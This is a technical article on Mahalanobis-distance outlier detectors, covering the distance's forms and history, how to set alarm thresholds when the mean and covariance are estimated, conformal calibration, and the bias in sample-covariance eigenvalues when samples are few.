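# Mahalanobis distance detectors and covariance estimation with few samples

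## The Mahalanobis distance and why it catches unusual combinations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation lies from the centre of a data set, in units of the data's own spread. The Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis developed it in the 1920s and 1930s to compare human populations by their body measurements. It is now a common tool for finding outliers. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, call it widespread in statistics and point out that anomaly detection, novelty detection and fraud detection are names for much the same problem.

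A detector starts with a reference sample of n observations treated as normal. These might be readings from a machine in good order, blood tests from healthy people, or the internal activity of a neural network on familiar inputs. Each observation has p numerical features. The detector turns a new observation's features into a single score, which should be low if the observation resembles the reference sample and high if it does not.

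The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together, so it can give a high score to an unusual combination of values that are each common. Plenty of adults are 190 cm tall and plenty weigh 48 kg, but hardly any are both that tall and that light. Checking each feature separately against its usual range would miss an adult with this combination, though it is enough to catch a body temperature of 43 °C.

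### Mean, covariance and the shape of the data

The mean μ is the list of the features' averages and marks the centre of the data. The variance of a feature is its average squared deviation from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations. It is positive when the two tend to be high or low together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

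The covariance matrix Σ is a p-by-p table with the features' variances on the diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. Standardizing the features first, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, makes every diagonal entry 1 and every other entry a correlation.

When features correlate, the cloud of data points is longer in some directions than in others. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular axes of this cloud, called the principal directions, and each one's eigenvalue, λ, is the variance of the data along it. These axes are convenient because deviations along different principal directions are uncorrelated.

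The multivariate Gaussian distribution extends the bell curve to p features. Its mean μ and covariance matrix determine it completely. Its surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids centered at μ, with their axes along the principal directions. For a single Gaussian feature, about 5% of observations fall more than two standard deviations from the mean.

Two standardized features with a correlation of 0.9 illustrate the points that follow. Their covariance matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. One principal direction is the line along which the features rise and fall together by equal amounts, with eigenvalue 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The other is the line along which one feature rises as the other falls by the same amount, with eigenvalue 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The data cloud is therefore long in the first direction and narrow in the second.

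In two new observations, (2, 2) and (2, −2), each feature lies exactly two standard deviations from its mean, so checking features one at a time cannot tell them apart. Straight-line distance from the centre cannot either, because it is √8, or about 2.83, for both. But (2, 2) lies inside the cigar near one end, while (2, −2) lies far off its side, where there is almost no data.

### Three ways to write the same distance

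With one feature, the natural score is the squared deviation divided by the variance, (x − μ)²/σ². With p features, x − μ becomes a column of deviations and the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ replaces division by the variance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The superscript ᵀ turns the column into a row, so the product is a single number. The Mahalanobis distance is the square root, d, but the squared form is easier to work with and ranks observations in the same order.

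Mayrhofer and Filzmoser write the product out as a sum over all pairs of features, in which each term is the product of two deviations and the matching entry of Σ⁻¹. In the example, Σ⁻¹ has 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26 on the diagonal and −0.9/0.19 ≈ −4.74 off it, which gives

d² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.8 x₁x₂) / 0.19

The two squared terms contribute 42.1 at both points, so the difference in score comes entirely from the cross term. The cross term contributes −37.9 at (2, 2) and +37.9 at (2, −2), giving totals of 4.2 and 80. If the features were uncorrelated, there would be no cross term and both points would score 8.

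Geometry gives a second form. Whitening is a linear transformation that turns correlated features into uncorrelated ones with variance 1, so that the cloud becomes round. As Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, explain, standardizing does half of this job: it fixes the variances and leaves the correlations in place. A matrix W does the whole job if it satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Substituting this into the formula for d² gives

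d² = (x − μ)ᵀ WᵀW (x − μ) = ‖W(x − μ)‖²

which is the ordinary squared length of the whitened deviation. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a paper on finding defects in industrial products, proves the same equivalence with a particular choice of W. It factors Σ into CCᵀ, where C is lower triangular (the Cholesky factor), and whitens with C⁻¹.

Infinitely many choices of W are valid, because a round cloud stays round when rotated. Kessy and colleagues write these choices as W = QΣ^(−1/2), where Q is any rotation or reflection. The choice doesn't affect d², because rotating or reflecting a vector doesn't change its length. In the example, the symmetric choice Σ^(−1/2) sends (2, 2) to (1.45, 1.45) and (2, −2) to (6.32, −6.32). The triangular choice C⁻¹ sends them to (2, 0.46) and (2, −8.72). The coordinates differ, but the squared lengths are 4.2 and 80 in both cases.

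Whitening also makes d² average p, the number of features, over the reference distribution, because each whitened feature has variance 1 and its squared deviation therefore averages 1. With two features, the average is 2, so a d² of 4.2 is about twice the average and a d² of 80 is 40 times the average.

The third form uses the principal directions. Let uᵢ be the unit vector along the i-th principal direction and λᵢ its eigenvalue. Rotating the data onto these directions and dividing each coordinate by √λᵢ is one of the valid whitenings, so

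d² = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ(x − μ))² / λᵢ

where the sum runs over all p directions. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) derives this form and then splits the sum in two, one part for the leading directions and one for the rest. In the example the split is total. The point (2, 2) lies entirely on the long axis, with squared deviation 8, and 8/1.9 = 4.2. The point (2, −2) lies entirely on the short axis, and 8/0.1 = 80.

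This is probably the most useful form to remember. A deviation of a given size adds nineteen times as much to d² along the short axis as along the long one, because the reference data hardly vary along the short axis. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser plot the same effect for a correlation of 0.8. The contribution from the pair of features is highest along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, where an observation can be very unusual jointly even though each feature looks unremarkable. Since d² is most sensitive to the smallest eigenvalues, a detector needs accurate estimates of them.

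### Probability density and changes of units

For Gaussian data, d² has a direct meaning in terms of probability. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2022), in *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator*, write the density f(x) in a form equivalent to

−2 ln f(x) = d² + ln|Σ| + p ln(2π)

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Only d² depends on the observation. The other two terms are constants, so ranking observations from low d² to high is the same as ranking them from high density to low. The density at (2, 2) exceeds the density at (2, −2) by a factor of exp((80 − 4.2)/2), which is about 3 × 10¹⁶.

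Computing d² requires only a mean and an invertible covariance matrix, so it can be done for data of any shape. If the data are far from elliptical, though, a low score need not mean that an observation is typical. Even when the data are perfectly Gaussian, the distance misses some anomalies. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) gives the example of a bank of sensors whose connections all break at once, so that every sensor returns the same idle value. This coincidence should worry an engineer, but if the idle value equals each sensor's mean, d² is zero, its lowest possible value.

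A more welcome property is that d² does not depend on the units of measurement. Straight-line distance does: recording height in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared deviation by a million, and height then swamps everything else. Suppose someone replaces x by y = Ax + b, where A is any invertible matrix. The mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ. Then

(y − Aμ − b)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (y − Aμ − b) = (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹ A (x − μ) = d²

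because each A cancels against its inverse. The result covers changes of unit and also any re-mixing of the features that loses no information. In the example, one could record the sum and the difference of the two features instead of the features themselves. The sum has variance 3.8, the difference has variance 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. The point (2, 2) has sum 4 and difference 0, and 16/3.8 = 4.2. The point (2, −2) has sum 0 and difference 4, and 16/0.2 = 80.

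Because d² is the same under every re-mixing of the features, it cannot show which of the original features went wrong. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw give an example with four uncorrelated features of variance 1. A rotation carries the point (10, 0, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 5, 5), and d² is 100 for both, even though one reading is far off in the first point and all four are well off in the second. Someone who has to repair a faulty sensor therefore cannot identify it from d² alone.

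### What each added feature contributes

The formula for d² handles all the features at once. Building up the same score one feature at a time shows most clearly why it is a joint score.

Put the first p − 1 features in a vector a and call the last feature b. Let μₐ and Σₐ be the mean and covariance matrix of a, let m and s² be the mean and variance of b, and let c be the column of covariances between b and the features in a. The best linear prediction of b from the other features is

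b̂ = m + cᵀΣₐ⁻¹(a − μₐ)

The prediction error e = b − b̂ has mean zero and variance

v = s² − cᵀΣₐ⁻¹c

The error is also uncorrelated with every feature in a, since its covariance with them is cᵀ − cᵀΣₐ⁻¹Σₐ = 0. If it were correlated with any of them, we could use that correlation to improve the prediction.

Now replace the feature b by the error e. Nothing is lost, because adding the prediction back recovers b, so this is one of the invertible changes that leave d² alone. In the new features, the covariance matrix consists of Σₐ in one block, v by itself in another, and zeros between them. Its inverse consists of Σₐ⁻¹ and 1/v in the same places. Therefore

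d²(a, b) = d²(a) + e²/v

Adding a feature b to a set of features a increases the squared Mahalanobis distance by (b − b̂)²/v, where b̂ is the prediction of b from a and v is the variance of the prediction error. If the features are jointly Gaussian, b̂ and v are the conditional mean and variance of b given a, by a standard formula that *The Linear Lasso* (2020) sets out. For other distributions, the identity still holds with b̂ as the best linear prediction.

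In the example, the first feature has nothing before it, so its prediction is its mean, and it contributes 2²/1 = 4 at both points. When the first feature is 2, the prediction for the second is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the conditional variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. At (2, −2) the error is −3.8, which contributes 14.44/0.19 = 76, for a total of 80. At (2, 2) the error is 0.2, which contributes 0.21, for a total of 4.2. The table adds two more values of the second feature, with the first held at 2.

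| Second feature | Prediction error | Added to d² | Total d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 4.21 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | −1.8 | 17.05 | 21.05 |
| −2 | −3.8 | 76 | 80 |

Surprisingly, the second feature in the third row is exactly average at 0, yet it scores far worse than a value of 1.8. An average second feature is unusual when the first feature is 2.

The triangular whitening from earlier is the same calculation. *Embracing Discrete Search* (2025), a paper on inferring causal structure from data, proves that each diagonal entry of the Cholesky factor C is the standard deviation of the error in predicting the corresponding feature from the ones before it. Each whitened coordinate is this error divided by its standard deviation, so the earlier −8.72 is −3.8 divided by √0.19.

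With more than two features, the distance can also catch combinations that no check on pairs could find. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x₃ be their sum plus independent noise with variance 0.01. For the observation (1, 1, 0), d² is 2 for the pair x₁ and x₂, and 1.99 for either of them paired with x₃. The average for a pair is 2, so every pair looks normal. But x₁ and x₂ together predict x₃ = 2, so the prediction error is −2. The identity adds this error's contribution, 4/0.01 = 400, to the 2 from the first pair, which makes the full score 402.

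Since e²/v is never negative, adding a feature cannot lower d². Ebtekar and colleagues prove a similar result for a much more general anomaly score, which measures how much further an observation can be compressed than its probability would suggest. Up to a constant, the joint score of a cause and its effect equals the score of the cause plus the score of the effect given the cause, and leaving variables out does not raise the score. For d², the features need not be in causal order, since any order gives the same total.

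The separate contributions do depend on the order. For (2, −2), starting with the first feature assigns 4 to it and 76 to the second, and starting with the second feature swaps the two numbers. Engineers who monitor factories have long had this problem with Hotelling's T², a statistic of the same form as d². When an alarm sounds, they want to know which variable to investigate, but T² can be split into p independent parts in more than one way, as *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (2009) notes.

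Mayrhofer and Filzmoser avoid choosing an order by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a payoff among players by averaging what each one adds to every possible coalition. Such averages usually take a lot of computation, because the number of coalitions doubles with each extra player, but for d² they simplify to a short formula. Feature k's share is its own deviation times the k-th entry of Σ⁻¹(x − μ), and the shares add up to d². At (2, −2) each feature's share is 40, which seems fair because neither contributes more than the other to the unusual combination. A share can also be negative. At (2, 1) the first feature's share is 11.6 and the second's is −4.2, because a second feature of 1 fits a first feature of 2 better than an average value would.

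Mayrhofer and Filzmoser score a coalition by setting every feature outside it to its mean. This is the same as leaving those features out only if they are uncorrelated with the features inside the coalition, although the paper remarks on the equivalence without that condition. In the running example, the first feature scores 4 when the second is left out, but 21.05 when the second is set to its mean, giving the point (2, 0). Their formula for the shares is unaffected, but a share measures what a feature's value adds compared with the feature's mean, not compared with leaving the feature out.

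*Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance* (2019) uses the increments to find the faulty features. It removes suspect features in sequence, measures how much the squared distance falls at each step, and flags a feature when the fall exceeds a cutoff. The suggested cutoff is about 6.6, which the square of a standardized Gaussian error exceeds 1% of the time. The paper presents this cutoff as a rough guide and acknowledges that the Gaussian assumption is unrealistic in its setting, but a fall of 76 would exceed almost any reasonable cutoff.

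### From comparing populations to scoring observations

The distance began as a way to compare groups. Chaudhuri (2020), in *C R Rao and Mahalanobis' distance*, traces it to a meeting of the Indian Science Congress in Nagpur in 1920, where Nelson Annandale asked Mahalanobis for help with body measurements of Anglo-Indians living in Calcutta. Annandale wanted to know how human populations arise by mixing, and Mahalanobis planned to compare the Anglo-Indian measurements with those of Indian castes, Indian tribes and European groups.

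The existing tool was Karl Pearson's "coefficient of racial likeness". Mahalanobis (1931), in *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta. Part II*, recalls calculating it for some thirty castes and tribes and coming to distrust the results. He thought it was adequate for testing whether two groups differ but unreliable for measuring how much they differ, because its value depended heavily on the sample sizes. He dropped the sample-size factor and developed a new coefficient, which he called D².

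Mahalanobis (1936), in *On the generalized distance in Statistics*, is the paper that later authors usually cite for the distance. For two populations with means μ₁ and μ₂ and a common covariance matrix Σ, Chaudhuri gives it as

D² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

This is the formula for d² with a second mean in place of the observation. McLachlan's *Mahalanobis Distance* illustrates it with a single feature and two groups whose means are 1 apart. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the distance between them is 1, and if they are also Gaussian and equally common, the best possible rule for assigning individuals to them is wrong 31% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and the means are still 1 apart, the distance is 2, and the error rate falls to 16% because the groups overlap less.

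Correlations also mattered for body measurements. *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta. Part III* (Mahalanobis, 1940) gives the correlations among seven measurements, including stature, head length and the width across the cheekbones, because they enter the generalized distance explicitly. Most were 0.4 or below, but the correlation between nose length and upper face length was 0.63 among adults because the nose makes up a large part of the upper face. A method that only added up squared differences would have counted the nose twice.

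Classification extended the use of Mahalanobis distance from groups to single observations. In 1939, excavators at an Iron Age camp on Highdown Hill in Sussex found a skeleton that might have belonged to a Bronze Age defender or an Iron Age invader. The statistician C. R. Rao, working in Cambridge in the late 1940s, used the skull as an example of the problem of deciding which of two populations a set of measurements more likely came from. As Chaudhuri explains, when the populations share a covariance matrix, the linear rule that R. A. Fisher proposed in 1936 assigns the observation to whichever population is nearer in Mahalanobis distance. Rao proved that this rule is optimal when the populations are also Gaussian.

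An outlier detector measures the distance from an observation to a single population. It has no second distance to compare this with, so it needs a threshold. In practice, it must also use estimates of μ and Σ.

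## Setting the alarm threshold when the mean and covariance are estimated

A detector raises an alarm when d² exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, one usually fixes a false-alarm rate α, the share of normal observations that may set off an alarm, and then finds the value that a normal observation's d² exceeds with probability α. For Gaussian data this value has an exact formula, which depends on whether the mean and covariance are known or estimated, and on whether the observation being scored was used to estimate them.

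### Known parameters, new points and reference points

If μ and Σ are known, d² is the sum of the p squared whitened features. For Gaussian data, these features are independent and d² follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. With ten features, 2.5% of normal observations score above 20.5.

Usually x̄ and S have to stand in for μ and Σ. Suppose a new observation arrives that played no part in computing them. Its deviation from x̄ varies a little more than its deviation from μ would, by a factor of 1 + 1/n in the variance, because x̄ is itself slightly off. The larger problem is that S misjudges the spread in the direction of the new observation. For Gaussian data, both errors fit into one expression:

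d² = ((n² − 1)/n) × A/B

Here A and B are independent chi-squared variables with p and n − p degrees of freedom. An F variable is the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom, so d² is p(n² − 1)/(n(n − p)) times an F(p, n − p) variable. *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* (Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, 2011) gives this distribution for an observation left out of the fit. When n is not much larger than p, B has few degrees of freedom and is sometimes close to zero, which makes d² very large.

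A member of the reference sample is different because it has pulled x̄ towards itself and stretched S in its own direction. The more unusual it is, the more it inflates the yardstick that measures it, so A turns up in the denominator as well:

d² = ((n − 1)²/n) × A/(A + B)

B now has n − p − 1 degrees of freedom, and A/(A + B), which lies between 0 and 1, follows the Beta(p/2, (n − p − 1)/2) distribution. In *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic Based on the Successive Differences*, Williams, Woodall and colleagues credit this result to a 1963 paper by S. S. Wilks and to later work by Gnanadesikan and Kettenring.

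The table compares the three cases for p = 10 and n = 30. Its last column gives the share of normal observations that score above the chi-squared cutoff of 20.5.

| Observation | Distribution of d² | Average | 97.5% cutoff | Share above 20.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with μ and Σ known | chi-squared(p) | 10 | 20.5 | 2.5% |
| In the reference sample | ((n − 1)²/n) × Beta(p/2, (n − p − 1)/2) | 9.7 | 16.7 | 0.1% |
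| New | p(n² − 1)/(n(n − p)) × F(p, n − p) | 16.6 | 41.6 | 26% |

The correct cutoff for new observations is about twice the chi-squared cutoff of 20.5. Using 20.5 flags about one normal observation in four instead of the intended one in forty. Testing it on the reference sample won't reveal the mistake, because fewer than one reference point in 900 exceeds it. The false-alarm rate falls slowly with more data. With ten features, the chi-squared cutoff still gives a rate of 6.4% at n = 100 and 3.5% at n = 300.

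The constants are easy to get wrong. A commenter on Stack Exchange reports that the Beta constant is inverted in an online version of a 2005 paper by Hardin and Rocke. There is a quick check, because the n reference distances always add up to (n − 1)p, so their average must be (n − 1)p/n. The constant in the table gives this average.

### The ceiling on reference scores and the tests for a single outlier

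Since A/(A + B) is less than 1, no reference point can score above (n − 1)²/n. This is true of any data, Gaussian or not. To see why, let L be a reference point's leave-one-out score: its squared distance from the mean of the other n − 1 points, using their covariance matrix. Holgersson and Dai (2014), in *High-dimensional CLTs for individual Mahalanobis distances*, connect the two scores by an identity that drops a factor close to 1. The exact version is

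d² = ((n − 1)²/n) × t/(1 + t), where t = (n − 1)L/(n(n − 2))

Drag the point away from the others and L grows without limit, but t/(1 + t) only creeps towards 1.

With n = 20, the squared distance of a reference point cannot exceed 19²/20 = 18.05. The chi-squared cutoff for ten features is 20.5, so it can never flag a reference point, even if a misplaced decimal point puts that point a thousand times too far out. The same cutoff would flag 48% of normal new observations. The limit also affects the rule of flagging anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. With one feature and ten observations, the largest possible deviation is 9/√10 = 2.85 sample standard deviations, so the rule cannot flag any of them.

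This mistake has appeared in published advice. Penny (1996), in *Appropriate Critical Values When Testing for a Single Multivariate Outlier*, showed that previously recommended critical values, p(n − 1)/(n − p) times an F(p, n − p) quantile, are unsuitable for finding an outlier inside the sample. The correct values are the Beta quantiles above, written in terms of F. Penny's example used laboratory results for 10 patients on 5 variables, where no patient's squared distance can exceed 8.1. With a 0.5% chance of a false alarm for each patient, the old formula gives a cutoff of about 134 and the correct one gives 7.8.

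The classical test for a single outlier, also due to Wilks, deletes each observation in turn and measures how much the spread of the data shrinks. It does this with R, the determinant of the scatter matrix (S times its divisor) after the deletion divided by the determinant before it. Cerioli and colleagues explain that a small R corresponds to a large d². The exact relation is d² = ((n − 1)²/n)(1 − R), so the candidate outlier is the observation with the largest d².

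The largest of n scores is bound to be high, and the cutoff has to allow for that. Wilks used the Bonferroni bound: the chance that at least one of n tests gives a false alarm is at most the sum of their separate chances. Testing each observation at α/n therefore keeps the overall chance at or below α. With two features the resulting cutoff has a simple form:

((n − 1)²/n) × (1 − (α/n)^(2/(n − 3)))

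For n = 30 and α = 5% this cutoff is 10.6, close to the 11 that the CBU statistics Wiki quotes from Barnett and Lewis's textbook on outliers. For ten features and n = 30 it is 20.1. That is lower than the chi-squared cutoff of 20.5, even though Wilks's test allows only a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole sample and the chi-squared cutoff was meant to flag 2.5% of the points. The corresponding test for one feature is Grubbs' test, which divides the suspected outlier's deviation from the mean by the sample standard deviation. LibreTexts' *Critical Values for Grubb's Test* has a table of its critical values.

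Cerioli and colleagues report that in simulations without outliers, Wilks's test has an error rate very close to the intended one. The test can miss outliers when there are several, because together they distort x̄ and S enough to hide one another. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (Doherty, McNicholas and White, 2025) describes an algorithm that fits one or more Gaussian clusters, removes the observation with the lowest density, and repeats. The algorithm then picks the number of removals at which the remaining distances best matched the Beta law, so the user doesn't have to specify the number of outliers beforehand.

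### False alarms over many tests

A detector that checks 1,000 normal observations a day at a 2.5% false-alarm rate raises an average of 25 false alarms daily. If k tests are independent and each has false-alarm rate α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, which at 2.5% is 53% for 30 tests and 92% for 100. Distances computed from the same x̄ and S are not independent, but Williams and colleagues use this formula as an approximation because the exact joint distribution of the distances is hard to obtain. Cerioli and colleagues give the example of anti-fraud services in the European Union, which have hundreds of trade transactions to inspect in each of thousands of markets. Testing each transaction separately would produce too many false signals to investigate.

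Raising the threshold reduces the number of false alarms but makes the detector miss more anomalies. By the Bonferroni bound, a false-alarm rate of 0.005% per test keeps the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 new observations below 5%. With p = 10 and n = 30, this rate raises the cutoff from 41.6 to just under 120, and the detector misses every anomaly that scores between the two.

It often makes more sense to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, needs a p-value for each observation, which is the probability that a normal observation would score at least as high. The procedure sorts the p-values in a batch of b observations, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/b, where α is the target rate, and flags the k observations with the smallest p-values. The cutoff loosens when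 many p-values are tiny, because a few false alarms among many true ones are a small share of the total.

### Thresholds that do not assume a Gaussian

The F cutoff assumes the data are Gaussian far out in the tail, where the reference sample has few points or none. If the data have heavier tails, the real false-alarm rate will be higher than the nominal one. The alternative is to hold out some normal observations, compute x̄ and S from the rest, and score the held-out ones. The simplest threshold is then a quantile of those scores.

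Conformal prediction makes this exact for finite samples. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define the p-value of a new observation, given m held-out calibration scores, as

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score)/(m + 1)

If the new observation is not an anomaly and is exchangeable with the m calibration observations, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. The chance that it is among the k highest is therefore k/(m + 1), whatever the distribution of the data and however good the detector is. A badly estimated covariance matrix doesn't change the false-alarm rate, but it causes the detector to miss anomalies.

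With m calibration points, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1% needs at least 99 points, a rate of 2.5% needs at least 39, and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a paper on robot safety, uses the equivalent threshold for a false-alarm rate α, which is the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 1% and m = 99, this is the 99th smallest score, which is the highest. With m = 98, the formula still gives the 99th smallest score, but there are only 98 scores.

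Even with enough points, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and a practitioner has just one, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With m = 99 and the threshold at the highest calibration score, the intended false-alarm rate is 1%. The true rate exceeds 2% if all 99 scores fall below the 98th percentile of normal scores, which happens with probability 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%. So about one user in seven gets more than double the intended rate, and the rate stays that high until they recalibrate.

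To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most α, a user who sets the threshold this way needs (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, which means 299 points rather than 99 for α = 1%. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) applies the same calculation to factory inspection, with the aim of setting a threshold that carries over to a type of product the detector has never seen. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 20%, 10% or 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 14, 29 or 59 independent product categories, respectively, even if none of them produces a false alarm. Taking more photographs of the same product does not reduce the number of categories needed. In their strictest analysis, Thai and Nguyen had only three or four categories for this step and never certified a usable threshold.

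Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different observations dependent. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average, but other methods fail. Fisher's combination test, which pools the p-values of a batch to test whether it contains any outliers, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when the batch is large and three times the size of the calibration set.

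The limit on small p-values matters more in batches. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, work through a case with 1,000 calibration points, a batch of 1,000 and a target false discovery rate of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, and the procedure raises k alarms only if k p-values are at most k/10,000, so it must flag at least ten observations or none. With a detector that separates anomalies perfectly, the procedure finds all of them if the batch contains ten, but only 3% of them on average if it contains five.

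Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Thai and Nguyen calibrated a detector on four normal images per product and then added noise to the test images. At a nominal false alarm rate of 20%, the detector flagged 34% of the normal images on one benchmark but was conservative on another. A larger calibration set doesn't help if its distribution differs from that of the test data. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), the false alarm rate stayed at about 8.7%, instead of the nominal 5%, as the calibration set grew a thousandfold. Reweighting the calibration events to match the test events brought the rate back to 5%, but reaching the same minimum p-value then took about twice as much data.

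### The cost of holding observations out

Observations used to calibrate the threshold cannot also be used to estimate the covariance. With 120 normal observations of ten features and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, a conformal threshold requires at least 99 for calibration, which leaves at most 21 for estimating x̄ and S.

For Gaussian data, the 1% cutoff from the F distribution is about 27 with n = 120 and about 86 with n = 21. Estimation also inflates the scores of anomalies, but not by enough to offset the higher cutoff. An anomaly with a d² of 40 under the true parameters would almost always exceed the cutoff with 120 reference points, but only about 40% of the time with 21.

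Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, study ways to use the same observations to fit the detector and set the threshold. In the leave-one-out version, each reference point is scored by a detector fitted to all the others, and the new observation's score is ranked among these scores. Most detectors need n separate fits for this, but the Mahalanobis distance needs only one because the identity connecting d² and L can be solved for L. The statistics program JMP also computes leave-one-out distances from the ordinary ones (*Distance Measures*, 2021). The guarantee is only approximate because, as Thai and Nguyen point out, the reference scores come from fits to n − 1 points and the new score from a fit to n.

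Full conformal prediction removes this asymmetry by adding the new observation to the reference sample, computing the mean and covariance of all n + 1 points, and ranking the new observation's distance among theirs. If the new observation is not anomalous, its distance is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-value is exactly valid, and no reference points need to be held out. The method requires a new fit for every observation, which is impractical for a large neural network but only a small matrix update here. It is probably the best distribution-free option for a Mahalanobis detector with few reference points.

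A rank-based p-value computed from n reference points cannot be below 1/(n + 1). With 30 reference points the smallest possible value is 1/31, or 3.2%, so this method cannot set a threshold for a 2.5% false-alarm rate. The F distribution gives a cutoff of 41.6 at that rate, but it assumes that the Gaussian shape holds beyond the range of the data.

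## Unstable and singular covariance matrices when samples are few

With ten features and 30 reference observations, the cutoff for new observations is about twice the cutoff for a known Σ, even though S is invertible and equals Σ on average. The problem is that the eigenvalues of S are more spread out than those of Σ. The errors are worst for the smallest eigenvalues, to which d² is most sensitive.

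### Why the small eigenvalues come out too small

Along any fixed direction u, the sample variance uᵀSu equals the true variance uᵀΣu on average. But the smallest eigenvalue of S is the lowest sample variance in any direction, and the lowest value tends to occur in a direction where the sample happens to vary too little. On average, the smallest eigenvalue of S is therefore below that of Σ and, by the same argument, the largest is above that of Σ. Ledoit and Wolf (2019), in *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, call this overfitting, because the same data are used to choose the direction and to measure the variance along it.

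The size of the error depends on p/n, the number of features per observation. A 1967 theorem by Marchenko and Pastur gives the distribution of the sample eigenvalues when p and n are both large. *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs* (El Karoui, 2010) describes the simplest case, where the features are independent with variance 1, so Σ = I and every true eigenvalue is 1. The sample eigenvalues then spread from (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))².

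| p/n | Smallest eigenvalue of S | Largest eigenvalue of S | Condition number | Average d² of a new normal observation, divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 34 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 3.80 | 1,440 | 10 |

The true condition number is 1 in every row, meaning the true variance is the same in all directions. Even with ten observations per feature, S gives a variance almost four times as large in one direction as in another.

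El Karoui points out that taking these numbers at face value means underestimating how much new data vary along the last principal direction of S. With p/n = 0.5, the variance along this direction appears to be 0.086, but the variance of new data is 1 in every direction. The squared deviation of a new observation along this direction, divided by the apparent variance, therefore averages almost 12 instead of 1. With p/n = 0.9, it averages about 380.

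El Karoui writes about investment. A year of daily returns gives about 250 observations, which is few for a portfolio of 100 assets. A program that searches for the least risky portfolio will choose combinations whose variance S underestimates, so the variance it reports is too low by a factor of roughly 1 − p/n, or 0.6.

When the true eigenvalues differ, the sample eigenvalues are still distorted in the same direction. In *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, Ledoit and Wolf (2012) describe the largest sample eigenvalues as systematically too high and the smallest as too low. They use the general form of the Marchenko–Pastur equation to relate the sample eigenvalues to the true ones.

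### How much estimation inflates the score

The overestimates and underestimates don't cancel when we invert S. Suppose a feature has variance 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimate is right on average, but its reciprocal is either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33 instead of 1. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) explains that because 1/x is convex, Jensen's inequality makes the average of 1/s² at least 1/σ².

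For Gaussian data with p features, the average of S⁻¹ has an exact formula, valid when n is greater than p + 2:

E[S⁻¹] = (n − 1)/(n − p − 2) × Σ⁻¹

Cosmologists need the inverse covariance to fit models to their data. They often multiply S⁻¹ by the Hartlap factor, (n − p − 2)/(n − 1), to remove the bias (*Bayesian Control Variates for optimal covariance estimation with pairs of simulations*, 2022).

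The average score of a new normal observation x follows in two steps. Its deviation x − x̄ has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ and, for Gaussian data, is independent of S. The score d² is also the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of S⁻¹(x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ. Averaging the two parts separately gives

E[d²] = (1 + 1/n) × tr(E[S⁻¹]Σ) = p × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1)/(n − p − 2)

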